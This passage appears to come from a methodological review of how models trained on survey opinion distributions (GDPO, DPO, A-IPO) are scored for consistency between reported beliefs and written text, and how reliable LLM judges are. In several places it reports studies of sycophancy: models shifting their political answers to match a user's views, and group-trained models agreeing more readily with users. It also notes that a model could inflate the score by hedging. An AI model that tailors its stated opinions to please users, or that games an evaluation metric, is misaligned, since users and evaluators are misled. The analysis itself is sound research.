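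Embeddings carry some information about agreement. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) reports that participants in online deliberations were more likely to approve of statements whose embeddings were close to their own, but cautions that shared topic, wording or style could explain this. Fu and colleagues had the same problem, because phrases copied from the question and stock moral expressions made unrelated perspectives look alike. They masked the common words and matched each perspective with at most one other. Their trained embedding system then matched paraphrased perspectives to the originals with an accuracy of 0.944, compared with 0.816 for the best of four small language models. The task only tested whether the system could recognise paraphrases, so we can infer little from this about whether it would detect a reversed opinion. Poole-Dayan and colleagues predicted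 people's ratings of how well a response represented them. A judge model was off by 0.66 points on average, and a method based on embedding similarity was off by 0.72.

Natural language inference (NLI) is better suited. An NLI model takes a text and a claim and classifies the text as entailing the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. Entailment corresponds roughly to asserting the opinion, and the absence of contradiction to being compatible with it. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (2025), a survey of the field, lists NLI among the standard ways to detect stances without training on the topic. Using NLI requires first turning each survey answer into a full claim, such as "The European Union has responded very badly to climate change".

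The scores depend heavily on which NLI model is used. Fu and colleagues scored several systems with two NLI models. On questions with five reference perspectives, Modular Pluralism averaged 31.4 out of 100 with one and 60.3 with the other. On questions with ten perspectives, Fu and colleagues' trained Qwen2.5-3B was marginally behind Modular Pluralism with one NLI model (25.8 against 26.0) and clearly ahead with the other (48.9 against 43.0). The first of these results is one of the exceptions to their conclusion that their own method wins under every configuration.

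Researchers can also train a classifier to label a text as for, against or neutral towards a target. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compared such classifiers with general models that had no special training for the task. None of the models saw a proposed answer, so this was blind choice. The figures are percentages of correct labels.

| Model | English texts | Chinese conversations |
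|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained for the task | 79.3 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 78.5 | 74.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.8 | 72.5 |

A small trained classifier was enough for single texts, but it fell well behind on conversations, where a reply may make sense only with the earlier messages. BPC is more like the conversations, since a response often depends on the survey question. All five general-purpose and specialised models tested without such training also did worse when the target was a full claim than when it was a noun phrase, and a survey opinion is usually a claim. Three labels are also too few for a five-class scale. A classifier would label both "Somewhat good job" and "Very good job" as "for", just as the merged film scale combines four and five stars.

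### What to do with a response that takes no side

A non-committal response refuses, hedges or sets out several views without choosing one. The survey judge can answer only "Yes" or "No", so a "No" may mean that the text contradicts the reported belief, is non-committal, or is about something else. If the judge answers "Yes" only when the text asserts the belief, BPC counts all three cases as mismatches.

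Suppose two models each produce 100 outputs. Of Model A's outputs, 60 express the opinion the model reported, 15 express a different opinion and 25 express none. For Model B, the corresponding counts are 45, 5 and 50.

| Treatment of non-committal responses | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as mismatches | 60/100 = 0.60 | 45/100 = 0.45 |
| Exclude them | 60/75 = 0.80 | 45/50 = 0.90 |
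| Count them as matches, if all mention the opinion | 85/100 = 0.85 | 95/100 = 0.95 |
| Report a third outcome | 60 match, 15 mismatch, 25 neither | 45 match, 5 mismatch, 50 neither |

How non-committal responses are scored decides which model comes out ahead. Excluding them favours Model B, which rarely contradicts itself but takes a side only half the time. It also lets a model raise its score by hedging on every question where it would otherwise fail. Counting non-committal responses as mismatches prevents this, but it treats a model that says too little the same as one that argues for the opposite of what it reported. Reporting them as a third outcome separates the two cases and lets readers compute either of the other scores.

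A non-committal response is correct when the model reported "Don't know" on the climate question. If 6 of Model A's 25 non-committal responses followed that report, they would be matches. Its score would rise to 0.66 if the other 19 counted as mismatches, or to about 0.81 (66/81) if they were excluded. The judge's instructions therefore have to distinguish a text that expresses uncertainty from one that expresses neither an opinion nor uncertainty. "Depends on the situation", which belongs to B3, needs similar care.

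The count of non-committal responses is likely to be the least reliable of the three. In their comparison, Li and colleagues used the neutral label for texts with no stance, unrelated texts and ambiguous ones. On the Chinese conversations, GPT-5.6 scored 83 for texts in favour, 79 for texts against and 59 for neutral texts on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms. It confused support with opposition in only 35 of 2,584 cases, so most of its errors were about whether a text took a side.

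## How did different kinds of training change the two scores?

Most of the evidence comes from a December 2024 experiment by Yao and colleagues, who devised the two scores for it. They trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, which were small and old even then, so the results may not hold for the far larger models in use now.

### Why DPO favours the majority

DPO learns from pairs of responses, and people who disagree produce pairs that contradict each other. On the climate question, someone who thinks the European Union has done a somewhat good job prefers a mildly approving text to a mildly critical one. Someone who thinks it has done a somewhat bad job prefers the reverse. Both pairs go into the training data with the same prompt $x$. The loss for a single pair, which training tries to make small, is

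$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability that the model assigned to it before DPO began. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that the researchers choose. The reward margin, $m$, measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred text.

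Swapping the two responses turns $m$ into $-m$, so any step that lowers the loss on one pair raises it on the other. If the approving text is preferred in a share $q$ of the pairs, the slope of the average loss is $\sigma(m) - q$. At the start, $m$ is 0 and $\sigma(m)$ is 0.5, so an even split gives a slope of zero and the model learns nothing from the disagreement. If 70% of the pairs favour the approving text, training pushes the model towards it, and the other 30% only weaken that push.

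The slope reaches zero when $\sigma(m) = 0.7$, but the model does not settle at 70–30 there, because $m$ includes the factor $\beta$, which is often 0.1. With that value, the model has to change the odds between the two texts by a factor of $(0.7/0.3)^{1/\beta}$, or about 4,800, to reach the minimum. On the climate question, 56 per cent of respondents chose "Somewhat good job" and 24 per cent "Somewhat bad job", a 70–30 split between the two. If both texts were equally likely at first, a model trained all the way to the minimum would write the approving one about 4,800 times for every critical one. Real training moves in this direction but stops well short of the minimum.

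Yao and colleagues tracked reward margins for majority and minority preferences and found the skew in practice. DPO favoured the majority's preferences, while their own method learned the minority's better.

### Choosing an opinion before writing

Group distributional preference optimization (GDPO) splits the task in two. It treats the probability of a response $y$ as a sum over the beliefs $b$ that could lie behind it:

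$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_b p(y\mid b, x)\,p(b\mid x)$$

The factor $p(b\mid x)$ is the chance that the model reports a particular belief. The factor $p(y\mid b,x)$ is the chance that it then writes a particular text. GDPO has a loss term for each factor, and training minimises their sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cal}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}$$

The calibration term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cal}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between the group's distribution of beliefs and the model's. It is zero when the model reports each belief as often as the group holds it. The preference term is the DPO loss with the belief added to the prompt:

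$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid b,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid b,x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid b,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid b,x)}\right]\right)$$

This removes the contradiction between the minority's pairs and the majority's. The model should prefer the approving text after "Somewhat good job" and the critical text after "Somewhat bad job", and it can do both.

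*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) provides separate evidence for fitting the distribution directly. It compares three ways of teaching survey answers to Meta's Llama-2-7B. Training only on the most popular answer gave the worst match to the population. Multiplying the training data 50- or 100-fold did much better, and training on the full distribution of answers did better still. This result is relevant only to GDPO's first term, because the model was trained to predict answer options and did not write longer texts.

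### The training data

For the opinion task, Yao and colleagues took questions from GlobalOpinionQA, along with the answers of people in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. They had GPT-3.5 turn the questions into dialogue, with a response for each answer option. The model had to match each country's distribution of survey answers. The film task used real Amazon reviews and their ratings.

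The researchers did not check whether each text expressed its option, and some answers on topics other than American nationalism are also doubtful. One question in their slides is what the availability of products from around the world means for the country. The response for "Somewhat bad" says that this "definitely has its pros and cons", that it is nice to have access to the products, and that local business needs support too. A reader who didn't know the label could easily take this for "Somewhat good". In that case, the preference term rewards a model for following a negative label with a balanced paragraph.

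### The results for CBC and BPC

The table gives BPC for the United States.

| Model | SFT | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.404 | 0.441 | 0.627 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.471 | 0.469 | 0.582 |

GDPO beat DPO by 0.186 on GPT-2 Large and by 0.113 on Pythia. This is as expected, since only GDPO, of the three methods, has a loss term that compares a text that fits a belief with one that doesn't fit the same belief. DPO added little to SFT on GPT-2 Large and nothing on Pythia. Pythia has more than three times as many parameters as GPT-2 Large but scored lower after GDPO, so there is no sign here that size alone helps. Even the best of these models wrote a text that failed the check in 37 per cent of cases.

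After SFT, Pythia scored 0.987 on CBC, the share of outputs whose class fits the description, but only 0.471 on BPC, the share whose response the judge accepted. So at least 516 of every 1,000 outputs began with a coherent report and went on to a response that failed the check. To get a high CBC, the model only has to learn which few words go with which label, and those words come straight after the label. The response is harder because the model has to keep to an opinion for several sentences.

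DPO lowered CBC. Its loss doesn't tie a class to its description, and lowering the probability of rejected outputs can raise the probability of outputs in neither half of a pair. This could be why the DPO model answered the climate question with "About right", which was not one of the options, though a single example can't confirm it. On GPT-2 Large, DPO made the reports less coherent and the responses slightly more faithful to them, so an average of CBC and BPC would have hidden both changes.

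The researchers also tested models that had no special training and saw only a few worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4o, with five examples, scored 0.429 on CBC, far below Pythia's 0.987. The published prompt template does not include the table that assigns answers to classes, so the score is weak evidence of whether GPT-4o contradicts itself.

BPC is a fairer comparison, because the judge can use the wording of the description even if the class is wrong. On the questions for Pakistan, GPT-4o with five examples had a higher BPC than GPT-2 Large after GDPO, so a larger model can write more consistent texts without being trained for consistency. GDPO was clearly better than the other training methods for the two small models, but the experiment doesn't show how much it would help a model that already follows instructions well.

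For the film reviews, Yao and colleagues published their results only as a chart.

### How much of the difference could be luck?

Yao and colleagues report no error bars. If each score came from 1,000 independent outputs, the standard error of a share near 0.47 would be about 0.016. Pythia's scores of 0.471 after SFT and 0.469 after DPO would then be indistinguishable, and GPT-2 Large's gain from 0.404 to 0.441 would be less than two standard errors of the difference. The gains from GDPO are too large for sampling error of this size to explain. Retraining the same model with a different random seed can also change the result, and the published scores do not show by how much.

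Some later studies repeat their measurements. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), for example, tests a method in which one model writes the perspectives of different demographic groups and another predicts those groups' answers. Across three full runs, the distances from the survey answers had standard deviations of at most 0.002. The method involves no training on opinion distributions, so its stability doesn't show how much GDPO would vary between training runs.

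### When the labels match the population but the texts do not

GDPO is supposed to reproduce a group's opinions, so Yao and colleagues also measured how far the model's distribution of belief classes was from the survey's. The Jensen–Shannon distance between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

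where $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) = \sum_k P_k\log_2(P_k/M_k)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Without the square root, the formula gives the Jensen–Shannon *divergence*, which many papers also abbreviate to JSD. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works on how models represent disagreement among people, ask researchers to state which quantity they report and which base of logarithm they use.

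GDPO brought the classes closer to the target distribution than the other methods did, but its calibration term acts only on $p(b\mid x)$. Users read responses drawn from $p(y\mid x)$, so the opinions they see also depend on whether the text follows the belief.

Suppose a model's classes match the survey perfectly on the climate question, so the distance is 0, and its BPC is 0.60, about what GDPO achieved. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume also that every text expresses exactly one of the survey's options and that the judge makes no mistakes. Then 40 of 100 texts express an opinion other than the reported one. How closely the texts match the survey depends heavily on which opinions those 40 express.

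| Opinion | Survey and model's classes | Texts if mismatches cancel | Texts if mismatches spread evenly | Texts if mismatches drift to the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good job | 6 | 6 | 13 | 0 |
| Somewhat good job | 56 | 56 | 38 | 96 |
| Somewhat bad job | 24 | 24 | 22 | 4 |
| Very bad job | 8 | 8 | 14 | 0 |
| Don't know | 6 | 6 | 13 | 0 |
| Distance from the survey | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

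The mismatches cancel if 20 outputs report "Somewhat good job" and argue for "Somewhat bad job", while another 20 do the reverse. The texts then represent the population perfectly, even though 40 of them contradict the reported beliefs. When the mismatches are spread evenly, each reported belief leads to a matching text 60 per cent of the time and to each of the other four opinions 10 per cent of the time. This doubles the share of the rarest opinions and shrinks the majority. In the last case, 40 of the 44 outputs that report a belief other than "Somewhat good job" still argue for "Somewhat good job". Almost every text then expresses the majority opinion, and the distance of 0.44 is not much better than the 0.52 of a model that always expresses it.

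The total variation distance between a model's reported beliefs and the opinions in its texts (half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions) can't exceed $1 - \mathrm{BPC}$, because only texts that don't match the reported belief can make the distributions differ. A BPC of 0.60 therefore allows a shift of up to 40 percentage points, and the last column shows a shift of that size.

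Even a model with a very high BPC may never express a rare opinion in the text it writes. For example, 8 per cent of respondents answered "Very bad job". A model could contradict itself every time it reported that answer, be consistent otherwise, and still score 0.92. Since GDPO is meant to preserve minority views, BPC for each belief class would be more informative than the overall average.

Yao and colleagues' published scores do not show which column of the table is closest to the truth. To find out, researchers would have to measure the opinions in the texts directly. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) has a suitable procedure, in which a model answers a survey question in free text and a classifier then decides whether the text expresses a preference for exactly one of the options. Researchers could count the results over many outputs to get a distribution of opinions, then compare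 it with the survey in the same way they compare the classes.

A more recent experiment suggests that the gap is real. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained Llama-3.2 1B to choose answer letters in the same proportions as American survey respondents. On questions the model had not seen, training reduced the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers from 0.22 to 0.13. This distance measures how far probability must move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other. But the training did not significantly change what the model wrote in free form. Unlike GDPO, the training had no term for the texts, so these results are roughly what the calibration term might achieve alone.

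Jo also trained the model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, where the answer is a word or short phrase instead of a letter. On unseen questions, the total variation distance from the human answers fell only from 0.74 to 0.67, and on 20 per cent of those questions the model gave no answer that any human had given. This distance is on a different scale from the one for the letter task, but the remaining error is plainly large. Training a model to match a population's answers seems much harder with even very short texts than with letters.

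A model can also describe correctly how a group's opinions divide but fail to produce answers in those proportions. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) calls this the knowledge-to-simulation gap. Distributions read from the models' token probabilities were less accurate than assuming that all answers were equally common. Results therefore depend on how the distribution is obtained, and Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating token probabilities, sampled answers and percentages stated by the model as interchangeable.

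### What later studies measured instead

Later researchers have reused parts of the GDPO experiment but have tended to replace CBC and BPC instead of repeating them on larger models. The closest successor, *A-IPO* (Wang, Ali and colleagues, 2025), trained the same two models with a method that infers the user's intention from the prompt. It kept response similarity, which compares a response with a reference text, and introduced two scores. The Intention-Consistency Score (ICS) is the share of cases in which GPT-4 labels a predicted intention as matching the true one. Response-Intention Consistency (RIC) is the share of responses that GPT-4 labels as faithful to the true intention.

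These are the percentages on their extended set of American questions from GlobalOpinionQA.

| Model and score | SFT | DPO | GDPO | A-IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, ICS | 75.5 | 83.2 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| GPT-2 Large, RIC | 49.0 | 70.1 | 70.7 | 77.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B, ICS | 54.9 | 68.3 | 67.6 | 85.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B, RIC | 19.6 | 24.8 | 26.5 | 37.9 |

GDPO's large lead over DPO almost disappears on RIC. On GPT-2 Large, their RIC scores differ by 0.6 points, or about three responses in a test set of 496. This does not contradict the earlier BPC result, because RIC compares the text with a target set in advance, while BPC compares it with the model's own report. A model that reported "Very bad job" and wrote text arguing for that answer would be consistent, but it would fail RIC if the target was "Somewhat good job".

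The training data also differ in a way that favours DPO. For each question, Wang and colleagues made the country's most popular answer the preferred one and drew the rejected answer from the rest. No pair therefore trains the model to prefer a less popular answer, so the problem that GDPO was designed to solve does not arise.

These results add to the doubts about response similarity. On GPT-2 Large, RIC rose from 49.0 after SFT to 70.1 after DPO, while response similarity rose only from 32.7 to 36.5. The opinions expressed improved a lot, at least as GPT-4 judged them, but the texts became only slightly more similar to the reference texts.

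*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies whether training a model on a group's opinions changes how readily it agrees with users. Zhao and colleagues adapted the recipe for turning surveys into dialogue and applied it to 13 American demographic groups and four somewhat larger models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Unlike in the GDPO experiment, a judge labelled each synthetic reply as taking the intended stance, refusing or hedging, and only the replies that took the stance went into the training data. This filter should remove many "pros and cons" texts, although Zhao and colleagues did not estimate how often it was wrong.

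Their main score takes ready-made replies for each option and checks whether the model gives the highest probability to those for the group's most popular answer. It uses neither a reported belief nor a judge. On questions where the groups' most popular answers differed, the models on average picked their own group's answer 29 per cent of the time before training, 38 per cent after SFT and 41 per cent after DPO. DPO's success fits the derivation above, since here too the preferred reply always expressed the group's most popular answer. Zhao and colleagues state that their results do not show whether the models reproduce the spread of opinion within a group. They trained each model only once per group and method, so their intervals for the differences between groups do not cover variation between training runs.

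None of these studies reports CBC and BPC for a larger model, and larger models may not match the population better. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, compared eleven models with human survey answers. When the models had no information about individual respondents, the total variation distance between GPT-4.1's distribution of party preferences and the real one was 0.67. The best model, a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, had a distance of 0.27. Across the tasks, neither size nor general ability reliably predicted how closely a model matched the human answers. Giving the models more information about each respondent usually improved their predictions for individuals, but sometimes worsened the match to the population at the same time.

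## How reliable is a stronger model as the judge?

Every BPC score depends on the judge that produced it, and Yao and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-4o mini, only on film reviews. They gave it the text of 500 reviews drawn at random from the Amazon data and compared each guess with the reviewer's own rating. It was right 70 per cent of the time on the five-point scale, even after they had tried several prompts, and 88 per cent of the time after they merged the scale into three classes.

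Some of the remaining errors occur because the judge misreads a review, and others because the review does not reveal its rating. One reviewer of *In Debt We Trust* found it "very enlightening", called it an eye-opener that all families should see, and gave it four stars. Nothing in the text explains why the rating was not five, so a careful human reader would probably guess five. To separate the two causes, the researchers could have asked people to guess the ratings from the same reviews. If people had also been right 88 per cent of the time, the errors would probably be due to the reviews, whereas if they had been right 98 per cent of the time, most of the errors would probably be due to the judge.

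In either case, the reviewers' own texts would get a BPC of only about 0.88 from this judge, although each reviewer wrote the text to go with the rating. A model that scored 0.88 would therefore do as well as people. It could score higher by writing blunter reviews, such as by opening every favourable one with "I loved this film".

The judge's 88 per cent accuracy is hard to assess without knowing how the ratings of the 500 reviews were distributed, which the paper does not report. If they resembled the ratings of *In Debt We Trust*, 82 per cent of which were fours and fives, a judge that always answered "loved it" would have been right 82 per cent of the time. Yao and colleagues also tried out their prompts on the same reviews they used to measure accuracy, which tends to inflate the result slightly.

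They report no validation for the opinion task, though all the BPC figures they give as numbers come from it. It is also unclear whether the judge for that task was GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. The result for film reviews doesn't apply to the opinion task, because the judge was blind only for the film reviews.

### High agreement can hide a weak judge

Researchers usually report one of three statistics. Percent agreement is the share of texts to which two labellers give the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects that share for chance, as it does for CBC. For scores on a scale, the usual choice is Pearson's correlation:

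$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two labellers' scores for text $i$, with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$. The correlation is 1 if plotting one labeller's scores against the other's gives a rising straight line, −1 if it gives a falling one, and 0 if the scores have no linear relationship. Because the formula subtracts each labeller's average, a judge that scored every text exactly one point too high would have a correlation of 1 with the true scores but zero percent agreement.

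Percent agreement is misleading when most texts match the reported belief. Suppose that 90 of 100 outputs express the reported belief and 10 do not. These three hypothetical judges each agree with the correct labels 90 percent of the time.

| Judge | True matches accepted | True mismatches rejected | Agreement | Kappa | Agreement if half the outputs were mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "Yes" | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0 | 50% |
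| Lenient | 88 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 90% | 0.24 | 59% |
| Even-handed | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.59 | 90% |

A judge's sensitivity is the share of true matches it accepts, and its specificity is the share of true mismatches it rejects. The lenient judge has a sensitivity of 0.98 but a specificity of only 0.20. A test on human-written texts would hardly reveal this low specificity, because nearly all of those texts match their labels. But it would matter a great deal for a model like GPT-2 Large after SFT, since the judge rejected about 60 per cent of that model's responses.

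### Judges compared with people

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, studied how the wording of political questions changes models' answers. Three judges (Gemma 3 27B, Command A and Llama 4 Scout) scored each free-text answer on a five-point scale, and the researchers used the median score. Three of the researchers then rated 200 of the answers. Their median rating correlated at 0.85 with the judges' median. The two medians were identical for 64 per cent of the answers and within one point of each other for 95 per cent, but for about one answer in five they fell in different categories (for, against or neutral).

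The human annotators agreed with one another no better than the judges did. The average correlation was 0.77 between pairs of annotators and 0.79 between pairs of judges. One annotator differed noticeably from the other two, apparently because they rated hedged answers as neutral.

All 200 answers came from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The judges agreed much less on answers from three closed models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Correlations between pairs of judges were 0.44 to 0.62 for these models, compared with 0.70 to 0.79 for the open-weight models. The 0.85 figure may therefore be too high for closed models, perhaps because their answers are less clear about what position they take.

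*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes a deliberately harder test. The researchers took 100 political responses from the experimental condition in which their three judges agreed least. Three volunteers from their laboratory rated each response on a seven-point scale from far left to far right. The judges' average scores had a correlation of 0.626 with the volunteers', which means they account for only about 39 per cent of the variance in the human ratings. This may be enough to detect a general trend, but it is a weak basis for judging a single text.

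Part of the difficulty is in the task itself, because people also disagree about what stance a statement takes. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) needed stance labels for 6,232 statements that people made in online discussions of proposals such as electing the American president by national popular vote. Four graduate students labelled 40 of the statements as opposing the proposal, neutral or supporting it, and all four agreed on only 15. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.558 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.370 to 0.706). This version of alpha gives more weight to disagreements between support and opposition than to disagreements between either one and neutral. Fleiss' kappa, which treats all disagreements alike, was lower, at 0.397, so most of the disagreements were about whether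 a statement took a side.

Goyal and colleagues then compared GPT-4o with the students. They set aside one student at a time and checked whether that student's label or GPT-4o's was closer to the average of the other three. GPT-4o was closer in 36 of the 160 comparisons, the student was closer in 10, and they tied in the other 114. The researchers report that GPT-4o matched or beat the student 94 per cent of the time, but most of those cases were ties. The test also favours cautious labels, because "neutral" is never more than one point from the average of the other raters, while a label on the wrong side can be two points away. Even so, the result is good evidence that GPT-4o can label stances about as well as one trained person, at least when it has worked examples for each proposal, as it did here.

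### Near-perfect labels and a correlation of 0.4

The largest of these datasets comes from *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), which studied how six AI systems respond to users with different politics. Two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, first labelled each answer as taking a position, refusing to take one, or presenting one side as plain fact. They then gave each answer that wasn't a refusal a score from 0 to 10. Over 27,828 answers, the judges chose the same label 93.9 per cent of the time (kappa 0.885). Their scores correlated at 0.923.

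These averages hide large differences between topics.

| Topic | Same label | Kappa | Correlation of scores | Scores at least 3 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 95.2% | 0.887 | 0.916 | 25 of 1,377 |
| Catalan independence | 93.5% | 0.868 | 0.957 | 44 of 1,891 |
| Climate change | 88.6% | 0.649 | 0.957 | 25 of 4,657 |
| Nazism | 98.0% | 0.249 | 0.877 | 194 of 2,606 |
| Pineapple on pizza | 93.9% | 0.598 | 0.968 | 11 of 3,222 |
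| Gun control | 96.2% | 0.926 | 0.400 | 507 of 2,323 |

The judges agreed most often on Nazism, but kappa is lowest there. Almost every answer took a position, so chance alone would have produced about 97 per cent agreement, and the few disagreements lower kappa sharply. This is the kappa paradox again, and the low value does not mean that the judges were careless.

On gun control, the judges almost always agreed on whether an answer took a position, but often disagreed about what the position was. The user had asked whether people should "just have free access to guns" and then pressed for a straight answer, so GPT and Grok often replied with a bare "Yes" or "No". The judges saw only the answer, which was unclear without the question. GPT-5.5 gave every bare "Yes" a 0, the most permissive score, and nearly every bare "No" a 6, while Claude Opus 4.8 gave both a 5. GPT-5.5 seems to have guessed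 the meaning from the scoring guide.

The choice of judge affected the result of Timoneda's test of whether Grok adjusted its answers on guns to users who had revealed only their view on abortion. With each step in the user's view from strongly anti-abortion to strongly pro-choice, Grok's gun-control score rose by 0.43 points with GPT-5.5 as the judge, but by 0.11 with Claude Opus 4.8, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Grok had in fact said "Yes" to free access to guns in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly anti-abortion users, and never to pro-choice users.

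One-word answers to the question of whether Nazism was evil caused the same problem. One judge gave many bare replies of "Yes" a 5 and the other gave them a 0, although in context they were unqualified condemnations. Once Timoneda scored such answers in context, Gemma's average after the last request for a straight answer rose from 5.26 to 10.

Yao and colleagues' opinion judge is given the question, so it should avoid this mistake. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) uses a fuller prompt, with the context, the question and both answer options. The prompt also allows a third verdict, but that verdict covers neutral texts, texts that apply both options equally and texts that cite insufficient information. A judge of BPC would still need to distinguish these three cases.

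### Hedges and neighbouring grades

It is hard for a judge to tell hedging from commitment, even with clear instructions. Timoneda told the judges to decide by whether the speaker endorsed the view expressed. "I think both sides have real merit" counts as taking a position, because the speaker endorses the balance, while "I can't take sides, but here is what each side says" counts as a refusal. The judges applied this rule very differently to light-hearted answers about pizza. When the user had not revealed a preference, DeepSeek's refusal rate was 90 per cent among answers on which the judges agreed, but 18 per cent by GPT-5.5's labels alone. A BPC judge would face the same problem whenever the reported belief was "Depends on the situation".

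Discarding disputed answers, as Timoneda did in the main analysis, makes the remaining labels look cleaner but can remove much of the data. It removed 28 per cent of Gemma's answers on climate change. Doing the same for BPC would make models that hedge look better than they are, much as excluding non-committal responses does.

Judges also often confuse neighbouring grades. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' data, most of the differences between the judges' median and the human median were only one point, and merging neighbouring ratings removed more than half of the film judge's errors. A five-class version of BPC would therefore count many small misreadings as contradictions.

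Small errors of this kind affect averages less than counts. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues recalculated their average effects with each judge alone, the results differed from those based on the median by only 0.09 points on average. The judges differed more on how often a change in wording moved a model from one side of an issue to the other. For the open-weight models, this happened in 7.8 per cent of cases with Command A as the judge, 8.4 per cent with Gemma 3 and 20.5 per cent with Llama 4 Scout. BPC is also a count of yes-or-no verdicts, so its level probably depends heavily on the judge's threshold for a yes.

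### Does a judge favour a side or its own family?

A judge's errors could also lean in one political direction. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025), a review of research on inferring people's stances from text, suggests that a politically slanted model might skew its labels towards liberal or conservative positions. It also cites evidence that further training on even a small amount of partisan text can shift a model's political orientation.

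The closest experimental test is *Poli-Bias* (2026), in which Claude Opus 4.5 compared pairs of responses about international conflicts and named the country that any inconsistency favoured. A second judge, GLM-4.7, gave consistent rankings of the models. Hiding the countries' identities had only a minor effect on Claude's scores, which is some evidence that names alone do not determine the verdict. But detecting unequal treatment across two texts is a different task from finding the opinion in one.

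*Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) provides more ambiguous evidence. Its three judges, from DeepSeek, Mistral and NVIDIA, agreed least about responses on Russia and Ukraine, and the DeepSeek judge differed most from the other two. A national or political leaning could explain this. It could also happen if stances on this topic are hard to classify and one judge generally classifies texts differently from the others. Human labels for the disputed responses would help decide between these explanations.

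None of these studies changed only a party label and measured the effect on a judge's verdict, so the influence of party cues remains uncertain. A simple experiment would be to take responses that quote "a Republican senator", change the words to "a Democratic senator", leave the argument untouched and compare the judge's verdicts. If the verdicts changed systematically, the party cue would be responsible.

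There is more evidence on whether judges favour models from their own developer. *Poli-Bias* and *Templated or fully synthetic?* avoid this problem by using judges from developers whose models they do not test. Timoneda could not, because both judges were among the six systems under study, and so recalculated the results with each judge alone. On abortion, GPT-5.5 counted 87 per cent of Claude's answers as refusals, while Claude Opus 4.8 counted 92 per cent. GPT-5.5 seems to have had a slightly lower threshold for saying that an answer took a position, rather than a bias against Claude, because it also counted 3 to 4 points fewer refusals than Claude Opus 4.8 for Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral. The gap for GPT's own answers was 2 points.

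The data from *Framing the Narrative* also suggest this. The largest difference between a single judge's score and the median of all three judges, 0.33 points, occurred when Gemma 3 scored its own responses. But it also scored Mistral Large and Llama 4 Scout below the median by almost as much, 0.32 and 0.29 points.

Neither result rules out favouritism in BPC, where one verdict is better for the tested model than the other. Yao and colleagues included GPT-4o among the models they tested, so its responses were judged either by GPT-4o itself or by a smaller model from the same family. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-2 Large on the questions for Pakistan may well be real, but a judge from another developer should have checked it.

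### Should people or trained classifiers do the judging?

The strongest practical argument for using a model as the judge is that people take too long to label large datasets. The students in Goyal and colleagues' study took about a minute per statement, so one person would have needed more than 100 hours to label all 6,232, and four people each labelling the full set would have needed more than 400 hours in total. GPT-4o was at least as close to the consensus as an individual student, so using one person instead would have done little to improve the labels.

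A large sample averages out only random errors. If a judge tends to accept hedged responses and one training method produces more of them, that method will get a higher BPC however many responses the judge reads. The best remedy is to have people check a sample from every model and training method in the comparison, because a judge that is accurate on one model's texts may be much less accurate on another's, as the gap between open-weight and closed models suggests.

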